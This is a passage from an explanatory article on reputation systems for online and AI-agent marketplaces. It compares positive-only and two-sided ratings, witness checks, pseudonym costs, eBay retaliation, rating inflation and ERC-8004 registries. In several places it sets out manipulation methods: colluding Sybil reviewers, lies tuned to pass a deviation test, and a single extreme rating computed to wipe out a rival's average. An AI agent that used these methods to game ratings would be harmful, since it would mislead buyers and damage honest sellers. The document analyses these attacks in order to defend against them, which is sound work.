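| | On | 0.1% | 0.85 | 1.00 |

Counting bad ratings as negative reduced losses in all three pairs, by a factor of 4 to 11. Unexpectedly, it also made the bad agents look much better on average. Kolonin and colleagues think scammers dropped off the list of acceptable suppliers so quickly that few clients were left to give them bad ratings, which let them return to the list repeatedly.

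That might explain an average score of 0.57 or 0.71, but it can't easily explain the last row, where the bad agents have a perfect average score and rank above the honest ones. Since clients choose at random from everyone above 0.4, they should have bought from scammers about as often as they did without any reputation system. Yet clients lost the same 0.1% in all five runs with Downrating on, including three in which bad agents averaged 1.00. The description of the simulation must leave out something that affects either the scores or the losses in these runs. The lower losses are encouraging, but they are weak evidence until someone explains this.

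#### When good ratings were enough

A positive-only record worked well in one of the simulated markets. With Downrating off, losses fell from 1.1% to 0.1% when the average honest purchase was 100 times the size of a scammer's fake one, instead of 20 times. Honest agents averaged 0.98 and bad agents 0.03. The accomplices' praise carried so little weight that there was almost nothing left for bad ratings to correct.

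This depended on weighting ratings by price. With unweighted ratings, clients lost exactly as much to scams as they did without a reputation system, because the accomplices made so many purchases and praised every one. A positive-only count can therefore be useless in a market where false praise is cheap, though it may be all that buyers need if false praise is expensive.

#### A more realistic market

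Later that year the group built a more detailed simulation, described in *A Reputation System for Multi-Agent Marketplaces* (Kolonin, Goertzel and colleagues, 2019). Suppliers sold different types of goods at different prices, and honest suppliers varied in quality. Clients could become dissatisfied and leave a supplier. Scammers belonged to rings of about eight members that praised each other.

This time, Kolonin and colleagues concluded that Downrating "consistently" made the results worse, and they left it off in their recommended settings. With those settings, losses to scams fell from 0.06% to 0.04% of spending in the market where honest trade most outweighed fake trade. No scammer scored high enough for the system to recommend them.

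They give no figures for the runs with Downrating on, and they judged the system both by how well it ranked honest suppliers and by how much clients lost. So bad ratings may have increased losses, or may have reduced them while making the ranking less accurate. A buyer worried mainly about fraud would accept a less accurate ranking if it reduced losses, but an honest supplier that lost business because of that ranking would not.

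## Is there a case for leaving bad reports out?

A false accusation can do more harm than false praise, because buyers who believe it stay away and may never find out it was untrue. The accused agent usually can't prove that a job went well. If a system ignores bad reports from witnesses, nobody can ruin an honest agent with false ones.

*CORE* (Michiardi and Molva, 2002) applied this argument to mobile ad hoc networks, where wireless devices have to forward each other's traffic. Forwarding drains the battery, so a selfish device uses the network without forwarding traffic for others.

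When a CORE device asks a neighbour to forward something, it stores the result it expects and listens to what the neighbour transmits. If it doesn't hear that result in time, it gives the neighbour a bad rating. Older ratings get more weight, so one failure caused by a broken link doesn't ruin a good record. If a neighbour's overall score becomes negative, the device refuses to serve it.

The reply to a successful request lists the devices that helped, and the requesting device raises their scores. Devices never share their bad ratings, since a malicious device could otherwise spread false ones to get others cut off from the network.

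### What immunity costs

Michiardi and Molva assume that misbehaving devices can't collude, so a device gains nothing by praising strangers. If they can collude, two accomplices can keep praising each other. Hoffman and colleagues object that honest participants then have no way to contradict the praise. They add that false praise in CORE also hurts honest devices, which look less cooperative than the cheats and so get worse service. A liar can therefore damage someone's relative standing even when accusations are banned.

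Even honest witnesses can mislead if they may report only good outcomes. Buchegger and Le Boudec (2003), in *Coping with False Accusations in Misbehavior Reputation Systems for Mobile Ad-hoc Networks*, argue that witnesses should report the same kinds of outcome that a device records for itself, because otherwise the reports introduce a bias. Suppose a neighbour forwards half of the traffic it receives, and a device has seen it succeed five times and fail five times. Four witnesses have each seen the same. If they report everything, the device has 25 good outcomes and 25 bad ones, and a Beta score of 0.5. If they report only successes, it has 25 good and 5 bad, and the score rises to 0.81. With 40 such witnesses, the score would be 0.97. CORE combines ratings by a different formula, but its witnesses can also only raise a score.

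The immunity argument would also justify refusing good reports, since that would stop false praise just as surely, or refusing all reports, since that would stop every lie. Buchegger and Le Boudec simulated devices that rely only on their own observations, and found that they could take unacceptably long to detect malicious ones, since each device has to encounter the bad behavior itself. Immunity to one kind of lie therefore justifies a design only if it is worth the information that the system gives up.

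Buchegger and Le Boudec accept that positive-only records suit people looking for the best of many trading partners. But the aim in an ad hoc network is to isolate malicious devices, and good reports alone aren't enough to tell malicious devices from new ones.

### Is a bad record worth keeping if names are free?

Another argument for ignoring bad reports is that a cheat can escape them by changing its name. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) mentions a woman who faked an eating disorder in an online support group. When the group found out, she moved to one for survivors of sexual abuse, and after that group banished her, she joined a third group.

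Their model measures the harm that free names do to everyone else. In each period, a large group of players meets in random pairs. Two players who cooperate get 1 each, and two who cheat get 0. If one cheats and the other cooperates, the cheater gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. After each period, newcomers replace a fraction $\alpha$ of the players. Everyone can see the past actions taken under each name.

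When names are permanent, players can safely trust newcomers. They cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who followed the rules in the previous period, and they cheat anyone who didn't. A player who cheats therefore gains 1 point now and loses 2 in the next period, if still in the game. When players can freely change names, a cheater returns as a newcomer and loses nothing.

The remedy is to make newcomers pay dues. Newcomers cooperate, but established players sometimes cheat them, so a cheat who drops its name has to pay again. To find how often this must happen, suppose established players cheat newcomers in a share $q$ of periods. A player who cheats and changes its name has a probability $1-\alpha$ of still being there next time. It then meets an established player with probability $1-\alpha$ and is 2 worse off than it would have been under its old name. With probability $\alpha$ it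 meets another newcomer and misses the gain of 1 from cheating them. The average loss is $2-\alpha$, and to cancel the gain of 1 from cheating, the dues must satisfy

$$(1-\alpha)(2-\alpha)\,q = 1$$

If players stay for ten periods on average, $\alpha$ is 0.1 and $q$ is about 0.58. The average payoff per period is $1-\alpha/(2-\alpha)$, or 0.947, compared with 1 under permanent names. Over an average stay, a player therefore loses about 0.53 of the 10 they would earn under permanent names.

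Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large group where players occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does much better than always distrusting newcomers. For example, players could distrust newcomers only after a period in which somebody cheated. But in a large group somebody cheats by mistake in almost every period, so newcomers would almost always be distrusted anyway. Honest newcomers therefore face distrust because they could be old cheats under new names.

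They see similar dues in real markets. New sellers on eBay may have to accept lower prices, and when strangers trade cards for the game Magic, the one without a reputation sends their card first.

The best argument for relying on good records comes from Friedman and Resnick, who conclude that positive reputations can sustain a good deal of cooperation, but not full cooperation, when players can freely change their names. Bad records are still necessary in their model, though. A cheat has to give up its name because other players refuse to cooperate with a name that has a record of breaking the rules. If the record stored only good acts, an established player could cheat and keep its standing.

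Under the Beta score, bad reports still matter for agents that score above a newcomer, even if new names are free. S would gain from a new name, but P, with 40 good outcomes, would have to commit more than 40 frauds before a new name gave it a better score. Until then, every fraud lowers its score. Free names in effect set a minimum score at the newcomer's level, much as SPORAS does by design, so bad reports have no effect on agents already at that minimum.

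### Who pays to stop whitewashing?

Low starting scores disadvantage honest newcomers. *Scrivener*, a file-sharing system that Hoffman and colleagues review, is designed to limit both this disadvantage and the abuse. A peer gives a little credit to new neighbours that it chooses itself but none to strangers that approach it, so a cheat can't collect a starting allowance from one peer after another. However, an honest stranger must either provide a service first or wait for a peer to choose it.

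An entry fee lets members trust newcomers at once, because a cheat would have to pay again. But the fee burdens people who are poor or plan to stay only briefly. Friedman and Resnick consider players who stay ten periods on average, where the rich value money a hundred times less than the poor. A player gains 1 by cheating and has a 90% chance of still being around to pay the next fee, so the fee would have to be at least 111 to deter the rich. Membership is worth about 10, so the poor would stay out.

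Sharing the fees among existing members returns the money to those who stay long enough, but it also encourages people to stay just to collect it. A bond that members forfeit only for misconduct ties up honest members' money without taking it, but somebody has to judge who misbehaved.

Friedman and Resnick prefer to give each person a single permanent pseudonym for each community. An intermediary issues it without learning what it is, using a blind signature:

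1. The applicant creates a new pair of cryptographic keys. The public key will serve as the pseudonym.
2. The applicant disguises the public key by multiplying it by a random number, signs the request with their real identity, and sends it to the intermediary.
3. The intermediary checks that this person has not had a pseudonym before and signs the disguised key.
4. The applicant removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the pseudonym.

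The intermediary knows who has a pseudonym but not which pseudonym each person has. It could guess by watching which new name appears after each request, so applicants should wait a random time before using theirs. Anyone may still use an ordinary name, but other members distrust it. In the model, this scheme restores almost full cooperation without excluding the poor.

The scheme needs reliable proof of who each applicant is, and even then someone could borrow another person's identity. Ford and Strauss (2008) propose "pseudonym parties", which people attend in person and where each receives one pseudonym. A program can't attend, so its owner would have to take the pseudonym and answer for everything the program does.

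Permanent names also reduce their holders' privacy, to a degree that depends on the size of the community. If one name covers all online auctions, a seller who commits fraud in one carries that record to the rest. But a trader who sells both sex toys and children's toys might have good reasons to want two names. Buchegger, Mundinger and Le Boudec say in *Reputation Systems for Self-Organized Networks* that an identity must at least last longer than it takes others to detect misbehaviour.

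### Checking reports instead of banning them

Persistent names make bad reports useful, but the reports can still be false. Buchegger and Le Boudec (2004), in *A Robust Reputation System for P2P and Mobile Ad-hoc Networks*, let witnesses report both good and bad outcomes and have each device check the reports it receives.

Each device keeps a Beta record of what it has seen every other device do, and shares only this record. It keeps a second Beta record that also includes the reports it has accepted from witnesses, and this is its current view of the other device's conduct. It also records how often each witness's reports were close to its own view. All of these records fade over time.

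When a report arrives, the device applies a deviation test. It compares the Beta score in the report with the score it already has, and the report passes if

$$|\text{reported score} - \text{own score}| < d$$

where $d$ is the largest gap the device will tolerate. A report that passes is added to the device's view at a low weight. A report that fails has no effect, unless it comes from a witness that the device already trusts.

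Suppose a buyer uses this method with $d=0.5$ and a weight of 0.1. Its current view of a seller is based on eight good outcomes and two bad ones. Two witnesses that it doesn't yet trust, Carol and Dan, send reports.

| | Good | Bad | Beta score | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's view | 8 | 2 | 0.75 | | |
| Carol's report | 7 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.08 | Accepted |
| Dan's report | 1 | 9 | 0.17 | 0.58 | Rejected |

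Carol's report lowers the buyer's score for the seller from 0.75 to 0.74. The buyer ignores Dan's report, which would have lowered the score to 0.70. The buyer also updates its estimate of how often each witness gives a deviant report, from one half to one third for Carol and to two thirds for Dan.

If the buyer trusts witnesses whose estimate is below a quarter, a new witness needs three acceptable reports in a row to earn trust, ignoring fading. After that, the buyer counts its reports even if they fail the test. A liar could therefore earn trust by telling the truth for a while, or by repeating what others have told it, and then start lying. Buchegger and Le Boudec call this intoxication. They reply that trust fades, and that each truthful report strengthens the buyer's accurate view, so a later lie changes it less.

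They also decided not to punish witnesses whose reports fail the test. A device can't be sure that such a report is false, and some witness has to be the first to notice that a device has started to misbehave. Punishing that witness would discourage the reports the system needs most. A scheme by Krishna Paul and Dirk Westhoff requires several devices to make the same accusation, and treats a lone accuser as the offender. Buchegger and Le Boudec point out that this may discourage true accusations too.

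#### The simulations

In 2003 Buchegger and Le Boudec tested a simpler version that used the deviation test but didn't rate witnesses. They placed 25, 49 or 100 devices on a grid, where each could watch up to eight neighbours, and moved them around after every ten observations. Each device had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being malicious, and the same three possible chances of being a liar. Some liars swapped the good and bad counts in their reports. Others inflated the bad counts of honest devices, or the good counts of malicious ones, by 20%. Each run lasted until every device had identified all the malicious ones.

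| Reports used | Speed of detection | Honest devices wrongly condemned |
|---|---|---|
| None | Slowest | Very few |
| All, including lies | Faster | Many |
| Only those that pass the test | Faster | Few |

The test kept most of the benefit of sharing reports. With few liars, detection was almost as fast as when every witness told the truth. It slowed as the number of liars grew but was still faster than when devices relied only on their own experience. The advantage was larger in bigger networks, where a device was more likely to hear about another before meeting it. Only liars who swapped the counts got honest devices condemned, and the test made this much rarer.

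The 2004 version, with witness ratings, also detected misbehaving devices much faster in a simulated network of 50 when they used each other's reports.

These results probably overstate how well the method works. In the 2003 simulations, malicious devices misbehaved 99% of the time, honest ones behaved well 99% of the time, and neither ever changed, so a device needed only a few observations to form an accurate view against which to judge reports. Devices were also classed as misbehaving only if their estimated rate of misbehaviour exceeded 75%, so an agent that cheated one client in three would not have been classed as misbehaving.

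### How much lying can the test withstand?

In *Analysis of a Reputation System for Mobile Ad-Hoc Networks with Liars*, Mundinger and Le Boudec worked out mathematically when the deviation test fails. In their model, an honest device watches an agent that behaves well with probability $\theta$. A share $p$ of the device's observations are its own, and the remaining share $\bar p = 1-p$ are reports from a liar, who always says that the agent behaves as badly as possible. An accepted report has weight $\omega$, and observations gradually count for less as they age.

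Take $\theta=0.8$, $d=0.4$ and $\omega=1$. The liar always reports a score of 0, which passes the test only if the device's own score is 0.4 or less. While the score is near 0.8, every lie fails. Suppose the score falls below 0.4 for some reason, so that the lies begin to pass. It then moves towards

$$\frac{p\,\theta}{p+\omega\,\bar p}$$

If 20% of observations are lies, this value is 0.64. On the way there the score rises above 0.4, the lies start to fail again, and it recovers to 0.8. If 80% are lies, the value is only 0.16, and the lies keep passing. The changeover comes at

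$$\bar p_c=\frac{\theta-d}{\theta-d+\omega d}$$

which is 0.5 in this example. Below this threshold lying has no lasting effect. In simulations with 45% lies the score always settled near the true value, but with 55% it moved back and forth between 0.8 and a false value of 0.36.

The threshold applies to the share of observations that are lies, not the share of witnesses who lie. A single liar can exceed it by reporting constantly, which is easy for a program, and Sybil identities would make its reports look independent. Reducing the weight of reports to 0.1, as in the example of Carol and Dan, raises the threshold from 50% to 91%.

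False praise is harder to block when the agent is fairly good. A report of perfect conduct is only 0.2 away from a true score of 0.8, so the device would have to set $d$ below 0.2 to reject it. With $d=0.1$, it could resist both extreme praise and extreme accusation as long as fewer than half of its observations were lies, but it would also reject many more honest reports.

#### Lies that pass the test

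Mundinger and Le Boudec assume that liars always exaggerate as much as possible, and leave subtler lies for later work. Buchegger and Le Boudec had argued that a lie small enough to pass would do little damage. That holds if the tolerated gap or the weight of reports is small, but a liar could do much better in the example above. Suppose it works out the device's current score and always reports a value just under 0.4 below it. Every report passes. If the score is $R$ and 20% of observations are lies, it settles where

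$$R = 0.8\times0.8 + 0.2\,(R-0.4)$$

which gives 0.70. With 45% lies, a share at which crude lying has no effect, the score would fall to 0.47. At a weight of 0.1 it would fall only to 0.77. The threshold is therefore a guarantee against crude liars, and a low weight is the better protection against careful ones.

### True reports that look like lies

The deviation test rejects surprising reports whether they are false or true. Suppose a buyer knows P from 40 good outcomes and gives it a score of 0.98. P then cheats a new client. The client's record of one bad outcome gives P a score of 0.33, so the gap is 0.64 and the buyer rejects the report, even with a generous $d$ of 0.5. If P cheats the same client ten times, the reported score falls to 0.08 and the gap grows to 0.89, so stronger evidence of cheating makes the report more likely to be rejected. The buyer also lowers its rating of the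 victim as a witness.

Buchegger and Le Boudec chose a $d$ of 0.5 for their 2003 simulations knowing that it would throw out some true reports and slow detection. In later work with Mundinger, Buchegger and colleagues compare the test to confirmation bias, the human tendency to dismiss facts that don't fit a theory. They defend it on the grounds that a device applies the test only to what others say and always accepts its own observations, which are highly reliable. This defence assumes, as they state, that an agent behaves the same way towards everyone. If Q treated its regular clients well and cheated strangers, the regulars would reject every true complaint, and their own experience would give them no reason to reconsider.

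A buyer with no experience of an agent has the opposite problem. Its own score is 0.5, and every Beta score is less than 0.5 away from that, so with $d=0.5$ it accepts every report. If it sets $d$ at 0.25, it accepts only scores between 0.25 and 0.75. It would then reject true reports of P's 40 good outcomes and S's 30 frauds, while accepting reports that contain very little information. The test works badly for the buyers who most need advice, unless they already trust some witnesses because of those witnesses' reports on other agents.

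Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. IGERT, an American research-training programme, describes a proof by Resnick and Sami (2008) about recommender systems, which predict what a user will like from other people's ratings. The proof shows that any method that can resist $n$ fake raters must, in the worst case, discard an amount of information from each genuine rater that grows with $\log n$. Preparing for a million fake raters instead of a thousand therefore only doubles the loss.

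*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* presents a protocol that limits the total damage each malicious or incompetent user can do, however many users there are. A user's worst-case loss grows more slowly than the number of interactions, so the average loss per interaction shrinks. Nobody has to decide whether a particular report is true. The guarantee also holds when honest users form several groups with incompatible tastes, where a simple test of agreement would treat one group's honest opinions as lies.

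A system can also check whether a deal took place, regardless of how surprising the report is. In TrustGuard, a framework that Hoffman and colleagues describe, the two sides exchange signed proofs of each transaction, and a report counts only if it comes with one. This allows P's first victim to report P but blocks accusations from anyone who never dealt with P. Real clients may still lie, and accomplices can trade with each other to get the proofs. Hoffman and colleagues warn that if a group of clients slanders a single agent but otherwise behaves well, it may be hard to tell whether the agent deserved the complaints.

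### When each design is better

Leaving out witnesses' bad reports makes most sense when agents can easily see misconduct for themselves, accomplices can't gain by praising each other, and a false accusation would cut somebody off from a service they need. The devices in CORE meet the first condition because they can listen to their neighbours, but nothing guarantees the second in an open network. Good reports may also be enough for a buyer who has many sellers to choose from and loses little from a bad choice, provided that false praise is hard to produce.

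Two-sided reports are better when one fraud can wipe out the gains from many good deals, or when buyers seldom deal with the same agent twice and so can't learn from their own losses. They work best if agents keep their names long enough for a bad record to matter. Where agents can easily take new names, a system should still record bad outcomes, because established agents have a reputation to lose. It should also give newcomers less trust until they have earned it.

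The deviation test suits networks in which agents treat everyone alike and each buyer has a fair amount of its own experience. In a market where a cheat can choose its victims, it is safer to require proof of the transaction and give each witness little weight, because the first true complaint can then still count.

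## What happens when people and AI agents write the reports?

A two-sided record contains bad outcomes only if somebody reports them. Many clients don't report them, so a system that accepts complaints can still end up with a nearly positive-only record.

eBay is the best-known example. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012), in *Engineering Trust*, studied its feedback as it worked until 2007. Of 742,829 users with at least one rating, 67% had no negative ratings, and 80.5% had more than 99% positive. In a sample of American sales, only 1.4% of buyers' ratings were negative, neutral or later withdrawn. Yet Bolton and colleagues cite an estimate by Dellarocas and Wood that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with about 21% of eBay transactions. The estimate rests on assumptions about why buyers stay silent, but even if it is several times too high, most unhappy buyers did not complain.

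### How sellers punished complaints

On eBay, buyers and sellers rated each other. The site posted each rating as soon as it arrived, so whoever rated second could respond to the first rating.

Bolton and colleagues looked for signs of this in about 700,000 sales from seven countries. Buyers and sellers each left a rating about 70% of the time. If they had decided independently, both would have rated in 49% of sales, but both did in 64%. Sellers rated 87% of buyers who had already rated them and only 51% of those who hadn't.

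The order of rating mattered most when the buyer was unhappy. In some sales, both sides left a rating and the buyer's was negative, neutral or later withdrawn. For these sales, the proportions that Bolton and colleagues report imply that sellers who rated second also gave the buyer a bad rating more than 80% of the time, compared with at most a quarter of the time for sellers who rated first. Some of this gap may not be retaliation, because a seller who rates early has often had no trouble with the sale so far. But the timing also suggests retaliation. Sellers who left a negative rating after a buyer's negative one typically did so within a day, whereas sellers took about three days after a positive one.

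A bad rating could hurt a buyer because about 65% of traders both bought and sold, and eBay combined their ratings from both roles into one score. Retaliating could also deter other buyers from complaining, since they could see it in the seller's history. The seller could then offer to withdraw the retaliatory rating if the buyer withdrew the original complaint, because eBay removed ratings when both sides agreed.

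The same habit of responding in kind also helped eBay record good outcomes. After a smooth sale, a seller would often tell the buyer that they had left a positive rating, or would leave one once the buyer had rated them. A design that ended all such exchanges might lose many good reports along with the threats.

### Hiding ratings until both sides have written

A site can prevent retaliation through simultaneous disclosure, publishing neither rating until both sides have submitted theirs or the deadline has passed. Bolton and colleagues found two markets that already did this.

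MercadoLivre, eBay's Brazilian site, kept ratings hidden for 21 days. Buyers there left a negative, neutral or withdrawn rating 18.7% of the time, about ten times as often as on the American and German sites. They were about as likely as buyers on those sites to leave a rating at all. Brazilian buyers may also have had worse experiences, for instance because of slower post, so hiding the ratings may not explain the whole difference.

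RentACoder, a site where programmers bid for contracts, switched from open to hidden ratings in 2005. The correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21, so the two sides were no longer simply responding to each other. But programmers received fewer ratings, and the average rating did not change significantly, so the switch did not reveal a large number of previously withheld complaints.

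The other option was to let buyers leave a rating that sellers couldn't answer. Bolton and colleagues tested both ideas in a laboratory market with 192 students. In each of 60 rounds, three buyers bid for a product from one seller. The winner paid in advance, and the seller then chose the quality, from 0 to 100%. Each percentage point cost the seller 1 unit of money and was worth between 1 and 3 units to the buyer. Buyers couldn't cheat, so a negative rating from a seller could only be retaliation.

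One group used open ratings like eBay's, a second used simultaneous disclosure, and a third used open ratings plus a separate score that only buyers could give.

| | Open | Simultaneous | Open, plus buyers' own score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who left a rating | 80% | 68% | 77% |
| Sellers who left a rating | 60% | 34% | 57% |
| Correlation between the two sides' ratings | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
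| Gains from trade, compared with open ratings | | 16% higher | 27% higher |

When product quality, price and the seller's record were the same, buyers who left a rating were about 8 percentage points more likely to make it neutral or negative in either new system than in the old one. The difference came mostly from products of middling quality, since buyers gave terrible products poor ratings under every system.

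Only the 27% improvement was statistically significant. The increase under simultaneous disclosure could easily be due to chance, but the number of ratings did fall. So the experiment supports one-sided ratings more strongly than simultaneous disclosure, though it doesn't show that simultaneous disclosure fails.

eBay added the separate buyers' score in 2007. In 2008 it went further and stopped sellers from leaving negative ratings for buyers. The overall quality of the marketplace improved after that change, as one would expect if sellers could no longer frighten buyers out of complaining. The cost is that sellers can't warn each other about dishonest buyers. That was a minor problem on eBay, where buyers paid first, but it would matter more in a market where agents do the work before they are paid.

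Simultaneous disclosure has another weakness when the seller is a program. A seller can hide a complaint until the deadline by not submitting its own rating. With a 21-day limit, an agent that serves 100 clients a day could cheat 2,100 of them before the first complaint appears. A shorter deadline would reduce the damage.

### Counting the buyers who say nothing

Fear of retaliation was not the only reason buyers withheld negative ratings. The economists Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis found that eBay buyers complained much more often than they left negative ratings, even when sellers could no longer retaliate. In *Learning from Online Ratings*, Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024) likewise describe buyers as less willing to rate a bad experience than a good one.

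If unhappy buyers tend to leave no rating, a missing rating is evidence that the buyer was unhappy. Nosko and Tadelis therefore divided a seller's positive ratings by all of its transactions, including unrated ones.

| | Positive | Negative | No rating | Positive share of ratings | Positive share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First seller | 700 | 5 | 295 | 99.3% | 70% |
| Second seller | 500 | 4 | 496 | 99.2% | 50% |

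The two sellers look almost identical by the usual percentage, but counting silent buyers reveals a large difference, which may reflect how satisfied the buyers were.

Nosko and Tadelis tested the measure in a field experiment on eBay. A randomly chosen group of buyers saw search results that gave more prominence to sellers who scored well on it. These buyers were more likely to buy again than buyers who saw the ordinary results. Because the assignment was random, this is good evidence that the measure identifies sellers who leave buyers more satisfied. It is weaker evidence about fraud, since slow delivery and poor packaging also put buyers off.

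The experiment used the measure without displaying it. If eBay displayed it, every buyer who left no feedback would visibly lower a seller's score, so sellers would have a strong reason to pester buyers for praise. A high score might then reflect how persistently a seller asked for praise more than the quality of the seller's service.

### Why ratings keep rising

Even when clients leave ratings, the ratings can gradually become less informative. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022) found in *Reputation Inflation* that average seller ratings rose substantially over time in five online marketplaces. In one marketplace for freelance work, the share of workers with a perfect five-star rating grew from 33% to 85% in six years.

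Better service could explain such a rise. In the INFORMS press release *Five-Star Rating?*, Filippas said that people were not more satisfied. But an earlier version of the study, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2017), attributed some of the increase in one marketplace to greater satisfaction and at least 35–45% of it to lower standards. So inflation probably explains a large part of the rise, but not necessarily all of it.

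Their explanation is that a rating's meaning depends on what everyone else gives. If most workers have five stars, future clients will take four as a bad sign. A client who thinks the work was decent then gives five to avoid harming the worker or facing an argument. This raises the average and makes four stars look even worse. It can happen even if nobody fears getting a bad rating in return.

A change at the marketplace supports this account. Clients gave candid ratings while a new feedback system kept the ratings private, but ratings started to rise when the marketplace began to publish them. Similarly, some Airbnb guests who privately say they wouldn't recommend a host still give a favourable public rating.

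When clients inflate their ratings, a buyer who ranks workers by average can still detect small differences, as long as some clients continue to give four stars. But a system that counts four stars as good, and only one or two stars as bad, would record almost no bad outcomes. The formulas for two-sided records can't correct this because the ratings are already inflated when they reach the formulas.

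Buyers need some information from ratings, so a marketplace could keep individual ratings secret but publish a score based on many of them. This would protect clients from retaliation, because a worker couldn't tell which client was critical. Clients who don't want to harm a worker would still be reluctant to give a bad rating, because the score would affect the worker's income.

### Gossip among language-model agents

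Agents based on language models may prefer to pass on good news, even though they needn't share people's fear of awkward conversations. Experiments with RepuNet, a reputation system from 2025, tested how such agents behave when they can gossip. Each agent forms an opinion of the others, and of itself, from its own dealings and what others tell it. It then decides which agents to stay connected to for future dealings.

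Cooperation among language-model agents can collapse when nothing stops some of them from exploiting the rest. With the reputation system RepuNet, cooperation survived in all three simulated scenarios. Cooperative agents formed clusters, and exploitative agents became isolated.

The agents also preferred to share positive gossip, although they were free to share negative gossip too. Their gossip therefore had a milder form of the bias designed into CORE, the system for mobile networks, which banned negative reports from witnesses.

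RepuNet worked despite this preference, perhaps because agents could learn from their own dealings and then cut their connections to a cheat. These measures would be much less useful to an agent that deals with thousands of strangers once each. The shortage of bad gossip would also help a cheat that treats its regular partners well, since those partners would spread good reports and its victims would tend to keep quiet.

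A designer can require agents to file a report after every job, with fixed questions about whether the work arrived and passed its checks. The record then depends less on what an agent chooses to mention and how polite it is, though the agent could still lie in its answers.

### ERC-8004 and the missing bad reports

ERC-8004, the Ethereum standard for registries of AI agents, allows a rating to be any number between $-10^{38}$ and $10^{38}$, with up to 18 decimal places, so there is almost no limit on how negative a report can be. The standard lets clients and developers decide what the number means, so one registry can hold star ratings, response times, revenue in dollars and the returns on an agent's trades.

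Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains from the launch in early 2026 until May 13. They also downloaded the files the records linked to and traced payments to agents. Their data covered 173,473 registered agents, but most registrations were placeholders. Only 3% of the agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that listed a service.

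Negative numbers are extremely rare. Xiong and colleagues count 20 on Base, or about one in 6,000 records, and none on BNB Smart Chain. (Elsewhere they give the number on Base as 1, but their summary of records tagged "identity" implies nine ratings of −10 on that chain, so 20 is more plausible.)

More than one report in 6,000 may be bad, because a rating of 0 or 5 out of 100 would be bad too, and Base has many ratings close to zero. But some of those aren't scores out of 100. Every "miner-vouch" record has the value 1, which presumably means yes. All 2,946 records tagged "trade" have the value 0, which could mean that every trade failed or that clients used the tag for something else. Among 19 records on Ethereum tagged "review", some seem to use a scale of 0 to 5 and others a scale of 0 to 100, so a 4 could be a good rating or a very bad one.

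Nobody can therefore work out the share of bad reports from the numbers alone. This makes the registry almost as unhelpful as a positive-only record, because complaints are useful only to buyers who can recognise them. Xiong and colleagues recommend a public list of each tag's unit, range and direction, along with one standard tag for an overall rating.

#### Who wrote the reports?

To find reviewers that might belong to one party, Xiong and colleagues traced who first funded each reviewer's account. An account needs a little cryptocurrency to pay fees, so someone who creates many accounts usually has to fund them. If two accounts lead back to the same original funder, directly or through other accounts, the method groups them and flags them as Sybil identities. It also matches addresses across the three blockchains.

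| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Strangers who withdraw money from the same exchange can share a funder, so a shared funder does not prove coordination. The method can also miss coordinated accounts, since it leaves out accounts funded through smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain).

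Some groups behaved in ways that are harder to explain innocently. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 accounts with the same funder wrote 21,863 records, about three-quarters of all feedback on that chain. On their busiest day they averaged one record every 14 seconds. On Base, one operator used a contract to fund 80 accounts. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the accounts were never active again. The exact percentages in the table are uncertain, but a few parties do seem to have written most of the feedback on these two chains.

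The flagged reports did more than inflate scores. For agents on Ethereum that also had other feedback, removing these reports lowered the typical score by 11 points. For such agents on BNB Smart Chain, removing them raised it by 9. The large group on that chain mostly gave scores of 70, which look more like automatic filler than false accusations. On Base, removing the flagged reports hardly changed the typical score. Their main effect there was to give a rating history to thousands of agents that would otherwise have had none.

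It's also unclear how many of the reviewers were AI agents. In *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, OB-David studied Ethereum up to June 9, 2026, and found that registered agents rarely rated each other. About 95% had received no feedback at all. Most ratings came from ordinary accounts, which OB-David takes as a sign that people are still largely in charge. But a program can also operate an ordinary account, and a person couldn't write thousands of reviews a day by hand. The registries are therefore poor evidence of how AI agents judge each other after doing real business.

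#### One extreme rating

The registry can summarise an agent's ratings as a plain average. To move the average of $n$ ratings from $m$ to a target $\tau$, an attacker needs to add a single rating of

$$v = (n+1)\,\tau - n\,m$$

The agent with the most feedback had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero. Submitting a rating typically cost about a quarter of a cent on Base and about 5 cents on Ethereum. Negative ratings are rare even though they are cheap and one could ruin a competitor's score in any system that used the plain average.

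Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would prevent this attack, because one rating of 0 would lower the agent's average only to 99.8. Many false ratings could still do damage, so Xiong and colleagues also recommend using the median, or an average that excludes extreme ratings, and limiting how much each reviewer can contribute.

The median can hide a lot of cheating. Suppose clients give 100 for a good outcome and 0 for a bad one. Q, with 40 good outcomes and 20 bad ones, has a median of 100, the same as P, which has never cheated anyone. An agent could cheat almost half of its clients without lowering its median. The median protects agents from false accusations because a minority of bad reports doesn't lower it, but true reports are discounted in the same way, so a two-sided record can become almost positive-only. Restricting the range of scores and limiting each reviewer's influence would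 protect agents without hiding occasional fraud.

### Paying for truthful reports

A client who has been cheated usually gains nothing by reporting it. A system could pay for reports, but a flat payment would reward false reports as much as true ones. *Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms* (Jurca and Faltings, 2007) describes schemes that base each client's payment on how its report compares with another client's.

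These schemes rely on how a client's own experience changes what it should expect others to report. Suppose half of all providers do good work 90% of the time and the other half do so 40% of the time. A client that gets a good outcome should expect a 75% chance that another client of the same provider gets one too, compared with 47% after a bad outcome.

The system can treat each report as a forecast $x$ of what another client will report, so that $x$ is 0.75 for a good report and 0.47 for a bad one. It then pays

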